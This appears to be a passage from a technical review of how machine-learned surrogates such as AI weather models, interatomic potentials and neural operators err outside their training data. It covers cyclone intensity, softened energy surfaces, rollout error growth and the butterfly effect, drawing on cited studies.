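Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran this kind of test on FourCastNet. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they made five training sets:

| Training set | What they removed |
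|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | Equally many states, picked at random from those without a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | States with such a pressure in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | States with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

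A pressure of 988 hPa roughly corresponds to a Category 3 cyclone in ERA5, so the "no strong cyclones" set contains almost nothing above Category 2. Sun and colleagues trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set, each starting from different random weights, for 25 models in total. They tested the models on the 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these storms Category 5, although more than 20 storms actually reached Category 5. Running five models from 51 slightly different starting states per storm gave 5,100 forecasts per training set for each choice of starting time.

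In forecasts that began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones followed the intensification for about a day. Their predicted intensification then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa. Other forecasts began a day after the crossing, when the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced training set. The models then predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures they had trained on. No forecast reached the storm's lowest pressures. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

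Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical example. Its winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the models trained on the full and random sets showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days.

The random set shows that losing a quarter of the data did little harm by itself. Sun and colleagues picked the 20 storms because they became extreme, which creates the same selection problem as the dispute over record-breaking weather. But the models trained on each set were all tested on the same 20 storms, so the selection can't explain the gap between the models.

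A forecaster who knew what the training data lacked could have predicted the direction of this error. The forecaster can identify tropical storms already below 988 hPa when the forecast starts, and the model will tend to predict them as too weak. The average error for all such storms is probably smaller than in this test, which left out storms whose pressure never fell to 970 hPa. The problem would be hard to notice without knowing what was in the training data. The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the 20 storms, and their forecasts contained no warning sign.

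One possible explanation is that these models had failed to learn some physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the storm's centre, *V* the speed of the wind around it, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *f* a number that represents the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is what it takes to keep the air circling. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not, and the models trained on all the data violated it about as much as those without strong cyclones. A model could therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without respecting the balance, and enforcing it might not have helped the others.

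### Learning from storms elsewhere

Removing strong cyclones from just one ocean hurt the forecasts less. Models trained without strong Pacific cyclones forecast that every Pacific test storm would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as models trained on all the data for 3 of the 13 storms and worse for the others, perhaps just because they had trained on fewer strong storms. Models trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also forecast that every Atlantic test storm would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. About 51% of the states that Sun and colleagues removed to make the "no strong cyclones" set came from the Western Pacific, and only about 9% came from the North Atlantic.

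Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones. The "no strong cyclones" set still contained many mid-latitude storms below 988 hPa, so a check of pressure alone would have put the test storms inside the training range. However, heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive mid-latitude storms. In the tropics, winds get markedly stronger as the pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but in the middle latitudes low pressure often occurs with weak winds.

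Sun and colleagues use the term *translocation* for learning about an event from similar events in other places. They think it explains why GraphCast forecast Dubai's rain so well five days ahead, predicting a peak of 55 mm. The training data included many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north, with at least as much rain and similar combinations of wind and humidity. But the researchers did not retrain GraphCast without those storms, which would have been very expensive, so the explanation is an inference from the cyclone experiment.

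The Dubai study also examined five of the wettest mid-latitude storms from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Picking the wettest storms exaggerates the shortfall, but the result still shows that a forecast can be much too low even when the training data include similar conditions. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai suggest that averaging is a cause. Five days ahead, FuXi forecast less than the local training maximum of 33 mm, but one day ahead it forecast 44 mm. The training data were the same for both, so they did not cap the forecasts at 33 mm.

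### Newer models and a possible counterexample

Sun and colleagues only conjecture that their result applies to other AI weather models. FourCastNet produces a single forecast, and nobody appears to have repeated the removal experiment with an ensemble model.

The closest evidence comes from ensembles that did train on strong cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. But both FGN and GenCast forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times. Both models kept a realistic link between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data. Because these models had trained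 on strong cyclones, weak forecast winds don't prove that such storms were missing from the training data. One possible cause is ERA5, which both models first trained on and whose own peak winds are even weaker. Later training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses did not remove the bias.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report what looks like successful extrapolation. Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a rainstorm in southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. They withheld from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall.

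However, Tsao and colleagues had set StormGen to produce extreme storms, whereas FourCastNet had to infer from the starting state that a storm would intensify. StormGen also overestimated Harvey's rainfall. Its median continuation produced 268 mm in 24 hours over two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. So although FourCastNet's forecasts fell back towards the training data, a model outside its training range can also err in the opposite direction.

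### Energy surfaces of atoms

Materials scientists face the same problem with models of atoms, and they can check it more easily, because they can calculate a reference answer for any arrangement they choose. An *interatomic potential* is a model that gives the energy *E* of an arrangement of atoms. The force on atom *i* follows from how the energy changes when the atom moves:

*f*ᵢ = −∂*E*/∂*r*ᵢ,

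where *r*ᵢ is the atom's position. A simulation computes the forces, moves every atom a tiny step, and repeats. The reference energies usually come from *density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that is too slow for large or long simulations. A machine-learned potential is a surrogate for DFT. It typically adds up one contribution per atom, each of which depends on the types and positions of the atoms nearby.

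The *potential energy surface* is the energy as a function of the positions of all the atoms. It is like a landscape in which each point is an arrangement of the atoms and its height is the energy. The slope at any point gives the forces on the atoms. A stable crystal lies at the bottom of a valley, called its equilibrium. To move from one site in the crystal to another, an atom has to cross a pass, and the height of the pass above the valley floor is the *migration barrier*.

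Close to the bottom, the surface is approximately a parabola. If *x* is the distance from equilibrium and *k* is the curvature,

*E* ≈ ½*kx*², *f* ≈ −*kx*,

and an atom of mass *m* vibrates at a frequency proportional to √(*k*/*m*). If a model's curvature is 20% too low, its energies and forces are also 20% too low, and its vibration frequencies are about 11% too low.

### Softened energy surfaces

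In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024; journal version 2025), Deng, Choi and colleagues tested three potentials meant to work for nearly all elements: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. The training data for all three came mainly from the Materials Project, a database of DFT calculations on crystals. Most of these calculations start from a plausible crystal structure and let the atoms settle, so the arrangements are close to an energy minimum. Surfaces, missing atoms and atoms halfway between two sites have higher energies and are rare in the data.

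On such arrangements, the three potentials mostly erred in the same direction:

| Quantity | Cases tested | Result compared with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Energy needed to create a surface | 147 surfaces | Too low, with a few exceptions |
| Energy of a missing, extra or misplaced atom | About 130 defects | Mostly too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 compounds | Too low in more than 90% |
| Barrier for a migrating magnesium ion | About 470 paths | Mostly too low |

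Deng and colleagues call this pattern *softening*. It can cause large errors in predicted ion movement, because the rate at which ions cross a barrier of height *E*ᵦ is roughly proportional to exp(−*E*ᵦ/*k*ᵦ*T*), where *k*ᵦ is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. The average error on the magnesium barriers was 0.30 electronvolts (eV) for MACE-MP-0, the best of the three, and 0.49 eV for M3GNet. At room temperature, a barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes ions appear to move about 100,000 times too fast, so a researcher searching for battery materials might pick a poor conductor. The potentials also underestimated the energy needed to mix calcium oxide with magnesium oxide, which would make the two seem to dissolve in each other more readily than DFT predicts.

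To measure softening, Deng and colleagues plotted the forces each potential predicted against the DFT forces for the same arrangements and fitted a straight line. The slope is the *softening scale*. A slope of 1 means the errors don't tend to make forces too small or too large overall, and a slope of 0.8 means the predicted forces are typically 20% too small. The researchers took 1,000 compounds that were not in the training data and sampled ten high-energy arrangements of each from a simulation at 1,000 kelvin. For all three potentials, the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the compounds.

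Missing data alone don't determine the direction of an error. The straight line fitted to small pendulum swings gave forces that were too large, whereas these potentials give forces that are too small. Deng and colleagues attribute the softening to training on mostly small forces, without deriving why the curvature should come out low. One simple mechanism would have this effect. Suppose a model estimates the curvature *k* from displacements *x*ᵢ, and its training slightly favours small values through a penalty λ*k*². The best fit is then

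*k̂* = *k* · *S*/(*S* + λ), where *S* = Σ*x*ᵢ².

With 100 displacements of 0.1, *S* is 1, and a penalty of λ = 0.1 makes the curvature 9% too low. Adding one displacement of 1.0 raises *S* to 2, as much as the other hundred combined, and cuts the shortfall to 5%. Neural networks are far more complicated than this toy model, but their training also tends to favour smooth functions.

### Correcting the softening with one configuration

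If every force is too small by the same factor, multiplying the energy by a constant *c* corrects them all, because the forces are derivatives of the energy. Deng and colleagues tried this with CHGNet on a compound of lithium, boron, phosphorus and oxygen. They kept the network fixed and fitted only *c*, using a DFT calculation of one high-energy arrangement of the atoms. On other arrangements of the same compound, the softening scale rose from 0.859 to 0.965.

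The average force error fell much less, from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström, or 13%. Even a perfect slope would have lowered it only to 0.162, because the remaining errors scatter in both directions. When Deng and colleagues adjusted all of CHGNet's parameters on ten arrangements instead of one, the error fell to 0.125. They describe a considerable fraction of the error as systematic, but estimate that correcting the slope would remove only about 15% of the force error across the 1,000 compounds.

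The softening scale also varies between materials, so a value of the constant *c* fitted to one could overcorrect another. A researcher therefore needs at least one new DFT calculation for each material, using an atomic arrangement high enough on the energy surface. Using the softened potential to help choose that arrangement can cause further problems.

### Softening in later potentials

More varied data seem to reduce softening. Deng and colleagues point to GNoME, a potential from Google DeepMind that showed pronounced softening when its developers trained it on M3GNet's dataset, and less, though still some, when they trained it on 89 million structures. Because both versions are the same kind of model, the difference is evidence that the training data are a cause.

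The missing conditions are probably not the only cause of the softening. CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 were trained on the same 1.58 million structures, but MACE-MP-0, which has about 11 times as many parameters, softened less. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) links the underprediction to the symmetry of crystals but describes the physical reasons for it as unknown.

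Potentials released in 2025 and 2026 often train on OMat24, a much larger collection that deliberately includes arrangements far from equilibrium. They should therefore soften less, but the figure of more than 90% applies only to the three older potentials, and how much the newer ones still soften is less clear. *ILMlip* (2026), which presents a family of fast potentials, notes that the field ranks potentials by how well their energies order crystals by stability. Its smaller models lose accuracy in quantities that depend on the curvature (second derivatives) of the energy, rather than in that score. A potential can therefore rank high and still soften, although a larger curvature error shows softening only if the errors mostly go in one direction.

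### Reference data that are wrong or inconsistent

Adding high-energy arrangements helps only if the reference calculations are sound. An important exception involves the *Hubbard U correction*. Standard DFT tends to spread electrons too evenly in compounds of some metals, such as iron oxide. The correction counteracts this by adding an energy penalty for partly filled orbitals:

*E*₊ᵤ = *E* + (*U*/2) Σ *n*(1 − *n*),

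where *n* is how full an orbital is, from 0 to 1, and *U* is a constant for each element. The penalty is never negative, so the corrected energy is never lower than the uncorrected one. For iron, the Materials Project uses *U* = 5.3 eV, so each half-filled orbital adds about 0.66 eV.

The Materials Project applies the correction to eight metals, including iron, cobalt and nickel, but only in materials that also contain oxygen or fluorine. This convention works reasonably well for listing the properties of separate compounds, but it gives a machine-learned potential two incompatible energy surfaces to fit. For example, if researchers calculate a slab of iron and a distant oxygen molecule separately, the iron gets no correction. If they calculate them together, every iron atom gets one, although none has a new neighbour. A potential that uses only each atom's immediate surroundings can't reproduce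 both results.

A natural compromise for such a potential is to place iron surrounded by iron on the lower energy surface and iron close to oxygen on the higher one. The predicted energy of the metal then rises as oxygen approaches, which acts as a repulsion that no consistent calculation would contain. A potential trained on the raw energies should therefore underestimate how strongly oxygen binds to these metals, entirely because of how the database was assembled. Adding more calculations under the same convention would not remove the conflict. Constant corrections to the energy of each compound can bring the two surfaces closer, but they leave the forces unchanged.

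This inconsistency is unlikely to explain the low vibration frequencies that Deng and colleagues found, because they excluded materials with U corrections from that test. In general, researchers can tell the two problems apart by recalculating the reference values consistently. This would remove the artificial repulsion but not the softening, because the high-energy arrangements would still be missing from the training data.

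Reference data can also be consistent but wrong. *ILMlip* reports an average error of 58 kelvin in the melting points of seven metals and salts, and attributes part of it to the DFT method used for OMat24. That method leaves out dispersion, a weak attraction between atoms, and is known to greatly underestimate the density of some molten salts. A potential that matched its training data perfectly would have the same errors.

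*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Gan Zhang, 2026) compared AI climate models with the data they had trained on. Those trained on output from the physics-based model SHiELD produced too many hot days, as SHiELD does, while one trained on ERA5 matched ERA5's number of hot days. Comparing SHiELD with observations would have revealed this error before anyone trained a network. The AI models also made an error they did not inherit, which that comparison would have missed. In summer, the correlation between land temperatures on one day and on later days fell below 0.1 within 8 days in the AI models, compared with 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5.

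## Errors that feed back into the next prediction

Most AI weather models produce a ten-day forecast as a rollout, in steps of 6 to 24 hours. A model that is very accurate over one step can still fail over many, because after the first step its inputs are its own predictions instead of real states.

Suppose engineers train a pushing model on pairs of cup positions recorded a tenth of a second apart. Every training input is a position that a cup really occupied. In a rollout, the model starts from a real position and then uses each prediction as its next input. If the first prediction puts the cup a millimetre too close to the gripper, the second input may show the two overlapping. Such an input is outside the training range, even though nothing unusual happened on the table. The training data did not determine how the model responds to it, so the next error may be larger.

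Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, measured how much error this feedback adds in a simulated fluid. The Reynolds number compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, and flows with a higher number contain finer swirls. Shi's method searches a library of flows with a Reynolds number of about 1,000 for the state most similar to the current one, then copies the change that followed, without using a learned predictor. On flows with a Reynolds number of about 10,000, its average error over ten steps was 38.3%. The error fell to 26.5% when the method searched with the true state at every step instead of its own prediction, so feedback accounted for about 12 percentage points.

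The copied changes show the same effect. Shi compared them with the real changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity stayed near 0.84 for all ten steps when the method used the true state, but fell from 0.84 to −0.07 when it used its own predictions.

### How fast errors can grow

Let *F* be the true rule that turns one state into the next and *M* the model's version of it. If *x*ₜ is the true state at step *t* and *x̂*ₜ the predicted one, the next error is

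*x̂*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ₊₁ = [*M*(*x̂*ₜ) − *M*(*x*ₜ)] + [*M*(*x*ₜ) − *F*(*x*ₜ)].

The first bracket is the old error after it has passed through the model. The second is the new error that the model would make even from the true state. Suppose the new error is never larger than η, and the model never magnifies the difference between two inputs by more than a factor *L*. Then the size *e*ₜ of the error obeys

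*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *L* · *e*ₜ + η.

A rollout that starts from the true state has an error of at most η after one step, η(1 + *L*) after two and η(1 + *L* + *L*²) after three. Adding up the series gives, after *T* steps,

*e*ₜ ≤ η(*L*ᵀ − 1)/(*L* − 1), with *t* = *T*,

or simply η*T* if *L* is exactly 1. Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, proves this bound for any learned one-step model. With η = 0.01, it gives:

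| *L* | Largest possible error after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.0995 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

All three models have the same one-step error, and a ten-step test would barely distinguish them. If *L* is 0.9, the error can never exceed 0.1, however long the rollout, because at that size the existing error shrinks by at least as much as each step adds.

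A low one-step error does not guarantee a low *L*. One-step tests compare predicted values with true ones, whereas *L* depends on slopes, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. In *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that a network can fit the values well and still learn the wrong slopes, which then amplify errors in a rollout. They address this by training the network on both the results and the slopes from a conventional solver.

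*L* can also differ between the variables of one model. Etienam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System*, built a surrogate for an oil reservoir that covers 3,298 days in 30 steps. Pressure differences in a reservoir even out, but gas moves in sharp fronts, and a small error in a front's position moves along with it. For gas, they put *L* at about 1.15 and the one-step error at about 0.003. In a version trained only on single steps, R² (the share of variation that the model reproduces) fell to about 0.38 for gas but was about 0.72 for pressure. A version trained on its own rollouts, with a penalty for breaking the flow equations, kept R² for gas above 0.90.

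Etienam and colleagues say that the bound accurately predicted the collapse for gas at around 1,250 days. Strictly, an upper bound can't predict a collapse, because it only limits how large the error can be. But the physics did indicate beforehand which variable was most at risk.

### Why the bound gives no direction

The bound adds up the sizes of errors and ignores their signs, so it describes the case in which every new error makes the old ones worse. For example, if errors in a single variable grow by a factor of 1.1 per step and the model adds a new error of +0.01 at every step, the final error after 50 steps is +11.6, which equals the bound. If the new errors alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, the final error has a size of 0.55. If their signs are random, its size is typically about 2.6, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

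The direction of a rollout error is therefore predictable only if the one-step error has a predictable direction and later steps preserve it. In a state with millions of variables, the steps also move errors from one variable to another, so a small but constant bias in wind can later misplace a storm, too far east in one forecast and too far west in the next.

The bound also keeps rising after real errors can no longer grow. Two unrelated weather maps differ by a limited amount, so once a forecast is as wrong as a map picked at random, further steps can't make it much worse. For a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, a bound of 11.6 doesn't rule out any possible value.

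### Coarse patterns first, fine detail later

Physicists model flows, waves and heat with *partial differential equations*, which describe how a quantity changes in space and time. A conventional solver solves one case at a time. A *neural operator* is a network that learns to solve a whole family of cases, so it can return the solution for a new starting state or set of forces in one pass. Engineers use neural operators as substitutes for slow solvers, and the weather model FourCastNet is built on one.

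Any pattern on a grid is a sum of waves, and a wave's *wavenumber* is the number of times it repeats across the grid. Low wavenumbers make up the coarse pattern and high ones the fine detail. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) reports that in most reported cases, networks learn low wavenumbers before high ones, a tendency called *spectral bias*. An analysis in *Learning Turbulent Flows with Generative Models* (2025) finds that training at first adjusts a neural operator mainly at low wavenumbers, and that training of realistic length leaves too little energy in the fine detail.

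Training with a squared-error loss does little to correct this, even apart from the loss's tendency to smooth over uncertain outcomes. Suppose the energy in each wave falls with the cube of its wavenumber, as it roughly does for large weather systems. Wavenumbers above 10 then hold less than 0.4% of the total energy in wavenumbers 1 to 100. A network could omit those 90 waves and still have a mean squared error of under 0.4% of the flow's energy.

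Over one step, that omission hardly matters. Over many steps it does, because a fluid carries itself along, so its equations multiply the flow by itself, and multiplying two waves produces waves of other wavenumbers:

sin(*ax*) · sin(*bx*) = ½[cos((*a* − *b*)*x*) − cos((*a* + *b*)*x*)].

Two fine waves with wavenumbers 50 and 48 produce one with wavenumber 98 and another with wavenumber 2, whose wavelength is half the width of the grid. If the network has lost the two fine waves, the next step omits their contribution to the coarse pattern, so an error in fine detail that may not matter by itself spreads to the large-scale flow people care about.

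*Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) describes this build-up as the main way spectral bias spoils long predictions. In its tests of one neural operator, errors grew faster than the flow's sensitivity could explain, so the surrogate was adding to the growth. Researchers disagree about how this happens. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* holds that time-stepping amplifies the small scales the network failed to learn. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) finds instead that fine-scale error after many steps depends on how much of it each step adds, and that fine scales are not specially amplified. If the second account is right, capturing fine detail better at each step should improve long predictions considerably.

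Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) used one such method in *Iterative Refinement Neural Operators are Learned Fixed-Point Solvers*. They added a module that corrects a neural operator's output several times, with a penalty on fine-scale errors that grows with each correction. The module cut the error on a turbulent flow by up to 56%. On another benchmark, it reduced low-wavenumber errors to about a third of their former size and high-wavenumber errors to about 2%. It could therefore recover much of the missing detail from the same inputs, so the training data must have contained that detail.

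### A stress test of 750 models

Shikhman tested how neural operators fail when conditions change. The test covered three designs:

- The *Fourier neural operator* (FNO) breaks a pattern into waves and processes a limited number of the longest ones.
- *DeepONet* uses one network to encode the input and another to encode the location where the user wants an answer.
- The *convolutional neural operator* (CNO) applies local filters at several scales.

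Shikhman trained 50 copies of each design on each of five equation families, 750 models in all, and then applied up to five kinds of shift: physical constants beyond the training range, new boundary or end conditions, a different grid resolution, longer rollouts, and small disturbances to the input. The *degradation factor* is the worst error under a shift divided by the same model's error on ordinary test data. These are the averages for the shifts that did most damage, along with the rollout result for a chaotic equation:

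| Equation | Shift | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (steady fields, such as heat from fixed sources) | Grid resolution | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| Poisson | Disturbed input | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | Long rollout | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Black–Scholes (option prices) | New type of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger (waves, such as light pulses) | Stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
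| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (a chaotic equation) | Long rollout | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The FNO had the lowest error on ordinary test data for all five equations, but it often degraded the most when the data shifted. On the Poisson equation, the CNO was the least accurate design on ordinary test data, but each shift affected it less than the other designs.

For fluid flow, the equation alone was enough to predict the main failure. Long rollouts roughly tripled every design's error, while almost all the other shifts raised it by less than 6%. In the other cases, the design mattered as much as the equation. On the Poisson equation, changing the grid severely worsened the FNO's predictions but did not harm the CNO's. On the Schrödinger equation, it more than doubled the CNO's error and left the FNO's almost unchanged. Shikhman suggests reasons for these differences, but presents them as interpretations,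 not proven causes. One is that the FNO's long waves suit the Poisson equation's smooth solutions but not rougher inputs.

A degradation factor divides a model's error after the shift by its starting error, so it doesn't show which model is most accurate after the shift. A model whose error rises from 1% to 18.4% has a factor of 18.4, and one whose error rises from 20% to 21% has a factor of 1.05, yet the first is still more accurate. The factors do show that accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to how much a model's error will grow. Copies of the same design also varied widely. For the CNO with new payoffs, the standard deviation across the 50 copies was 7.8, so even someone who knew the equation, the design and the shift could not have predicted one copy's error precisely.

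Shi's fluid experiment does compare the errors themselves. On the flows with ten times the Reynolds number of the training data, the error was 46.7% for an FNO and 34.7% for a U-Net, a convolutional network that works at several scales. The FNO's developers had found it more accurate than a U-Net within the training range. But Shi's U-Net had about 17 times as many parameters as the FNO, so its design may not be the only reason it did better.

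### Training on the model's own rollouts

Rollouts feed a model inputs that were not in its training data, so an obvious remedy is to train it on such inputs. In *push-forward* training, engineers run the model for several steps on its own output, then adjust it to reduce the resulting errors.

*HERO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with the model's past failures. During training, the method also runs an older copy of the model, and runs the current model from a slightly disturbed start. It selects the worst of these rollouts, judged by error, wave content, energy and how fast the error grows. The current model then receives an extra penalty unless it beats that rollout by a set margin, which gives more weight to cases where it has not yet improved. The finished model needs no extra computation to run.

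They tested the method on nine equations, and counted a rollout as stable for as long as its error stayed within 10%, up to 100 steps. For an FNO, the results on three of them were:

| Equation | Measure | One-step training | Push-forward | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (a simple model of shock waves) | Stable steps | 35.6 | 68.0 | 81.7 |
| Burgers | Relative error at step 100 | 0.541 | 0.236 | 0.153 |
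| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Stable steps | 43.8 | 44.7 | 53.3 |
| Navier–Stokes (decaying turbulence) | Stable steps | 17.6 | 22.3 | 26.5 |
| Navier–Stokes | Relative error at step 100 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

HERO builds on push-forward training, which accounted for most of the gain over one-step training on the Burgers equation. Compared with push-forward training, HERO cut the error at step 100 of a rollout by 35% but the one-step error by only 7%, so it seems to slow the growth of errors more than it improves single predictions.

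The turbulence results are much weaker. A relative error of 4.1 means that the error is about four times as large as the flow, so the forecast is useless long before step 100. The training range still matters. When the researchers lowered the viscosity of a different flow below its training value, HERO still had a typical error of 0.74 over 100 steps, about half the 1.49 from one-step training.

Training every model to have an *L* below 1 would make some of them inaccurate. Rollouts from such a model gradually lose information about where they started, so they end up in the same place from any two starting states. That is right for a cup that slides to a halt. But the atmosphere is chaotic and amplifies small differences, so a model that damped them all would predict it incorrectly, even though its rollouts would be stable.

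### Tiny disturbances in the atmosphere

Chaos alone does not set a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone could forecast. If errors double every day regardless of their size, making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate adds about ten days of useful forecast, and doing so again adds ten more.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the atmosphere grow faster at smaller scales, so measuring at ever finer scales extends a forecast by less and less. In an illustrative case, an error takes eight days to spread from large weather systems to the whole planet, four days to reach those systems from the next smaller scale, two days from the scale below that, and so on. The sum 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … never exceeds 16 days, however small the scale at which the error begins. Researchers now use the term *butterfly effect* for this limit, which is roughly two weeks for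 weather forecasts.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, were the first to look for the butterfly effect in an AI weather model. They ran Pangu-Weather and a physics-based model, ICON, five times each from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in weather measurements. They measured the spread of each model's forecasts by the variance of the winds across its five runs. The variance rose sharply within hours in ICON but only tripled in three days in Pangu-Weather, which left it five orders of magnitude too small. Taken at face value, Pangu-Weather's results would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

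With starting differences of the usual size, the two models roughly agreed, though Pangu-Weather's spread after three days was about half of ICON's. The fault therefore does little harm to forecasts made with present-day measurements. But someone who used Pangu-Weather to estimate the value of much more accurate measurements would always overestimate it.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the experiment with six AI models, including GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based solver with a neural network. In ICON, the variance grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where rain was falling. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth, and in others it came from numerical noise scattered across the globe, regardless of rain. In FourCastNet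 and NeuralGCM, the fast growth vanished when the researchers ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Because models of very different size and design all failed, Selz and Craig suspect that the training data is the cause.

### Better forecasts from coarser data

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, using a simple chaotic system in which 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, interact with 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design with the same squared-error loss and changed only the data. Networks trained on just the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. In networks trained on every variable at the shortest time step, small initial differences grew rapidly, much as they do in the real system, but errors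 on the slow variables were about seven times as large.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the coarse data, which leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. Averaging over possible outcomes can't be the main reason, since all the networks were trained on squared error. Without the fast motions, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. A lossy model can therefore forecast large-scale weather better than a more complete one, because it learns the average influence of the fine detail without the errors that detail would add.

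Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps, showed the same trade-off. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small disturbances grew rapidly, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

The Pangu-Weather comparison is harder to interpret because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so its errors have more chances to compound. Its spread at the smallest scales also rose above what is physically possible, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth only "butterfly-like". The simple system is better evidence because taking more, shorter steps did not produce the effect in networks trained without the fast variables.

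### Models that generate their own spread

These experiments mostly used models that give one forecast per starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that generate ensembles by design: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. In all four, uncertainty moved from small scales to large ones over five days, as it should, but the models still had trouble with the rapid early growth of small-scale errors.

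The evidence on early growth is weaker than it appears. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the four models started with about as much spread as the atmosphere allows, so it had no room to grow. Only NeuralGCM started well below that level, with less than a tenth of the spread of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and it did not catch up. Chen and colleagues also let each model create its own initial spread, which is far larger than the disturbances that Selz and Craig used.

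Their results on energy show that errors in fine detail can go in either direction. Single-forecast AI models tend to have too little energy at small scales. GenCast and AIFS-ENS instead accumulated energy there, and Chen and colleagues point out that both generate their ensembles from noise that is unrelated from one place to the next. These two models and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of energy overall but did not pass it from small scales to large ones as the atmosphere does, a fault that checking only the total energy would not have revealed.

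Chen and colleagues started their forecasts on 26 June 2021, the same date Selz and Craig used in both of their studies. Selz and Craig chose it because strong thunderstorms were developing over North America. The averages in all three studies still include many kinds of weather because they cover the whole globe. Nobody can disturb the real atmosphere and run it twice, so the standard for realistic growth is itself a simulation. Selz and Craig's most detailed simulation consisted of five three-day ICON runs and took 1.3 million processor-core hours, compared with 16 for Pangu-Weather.

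## Video and language models that predict what looks plausible

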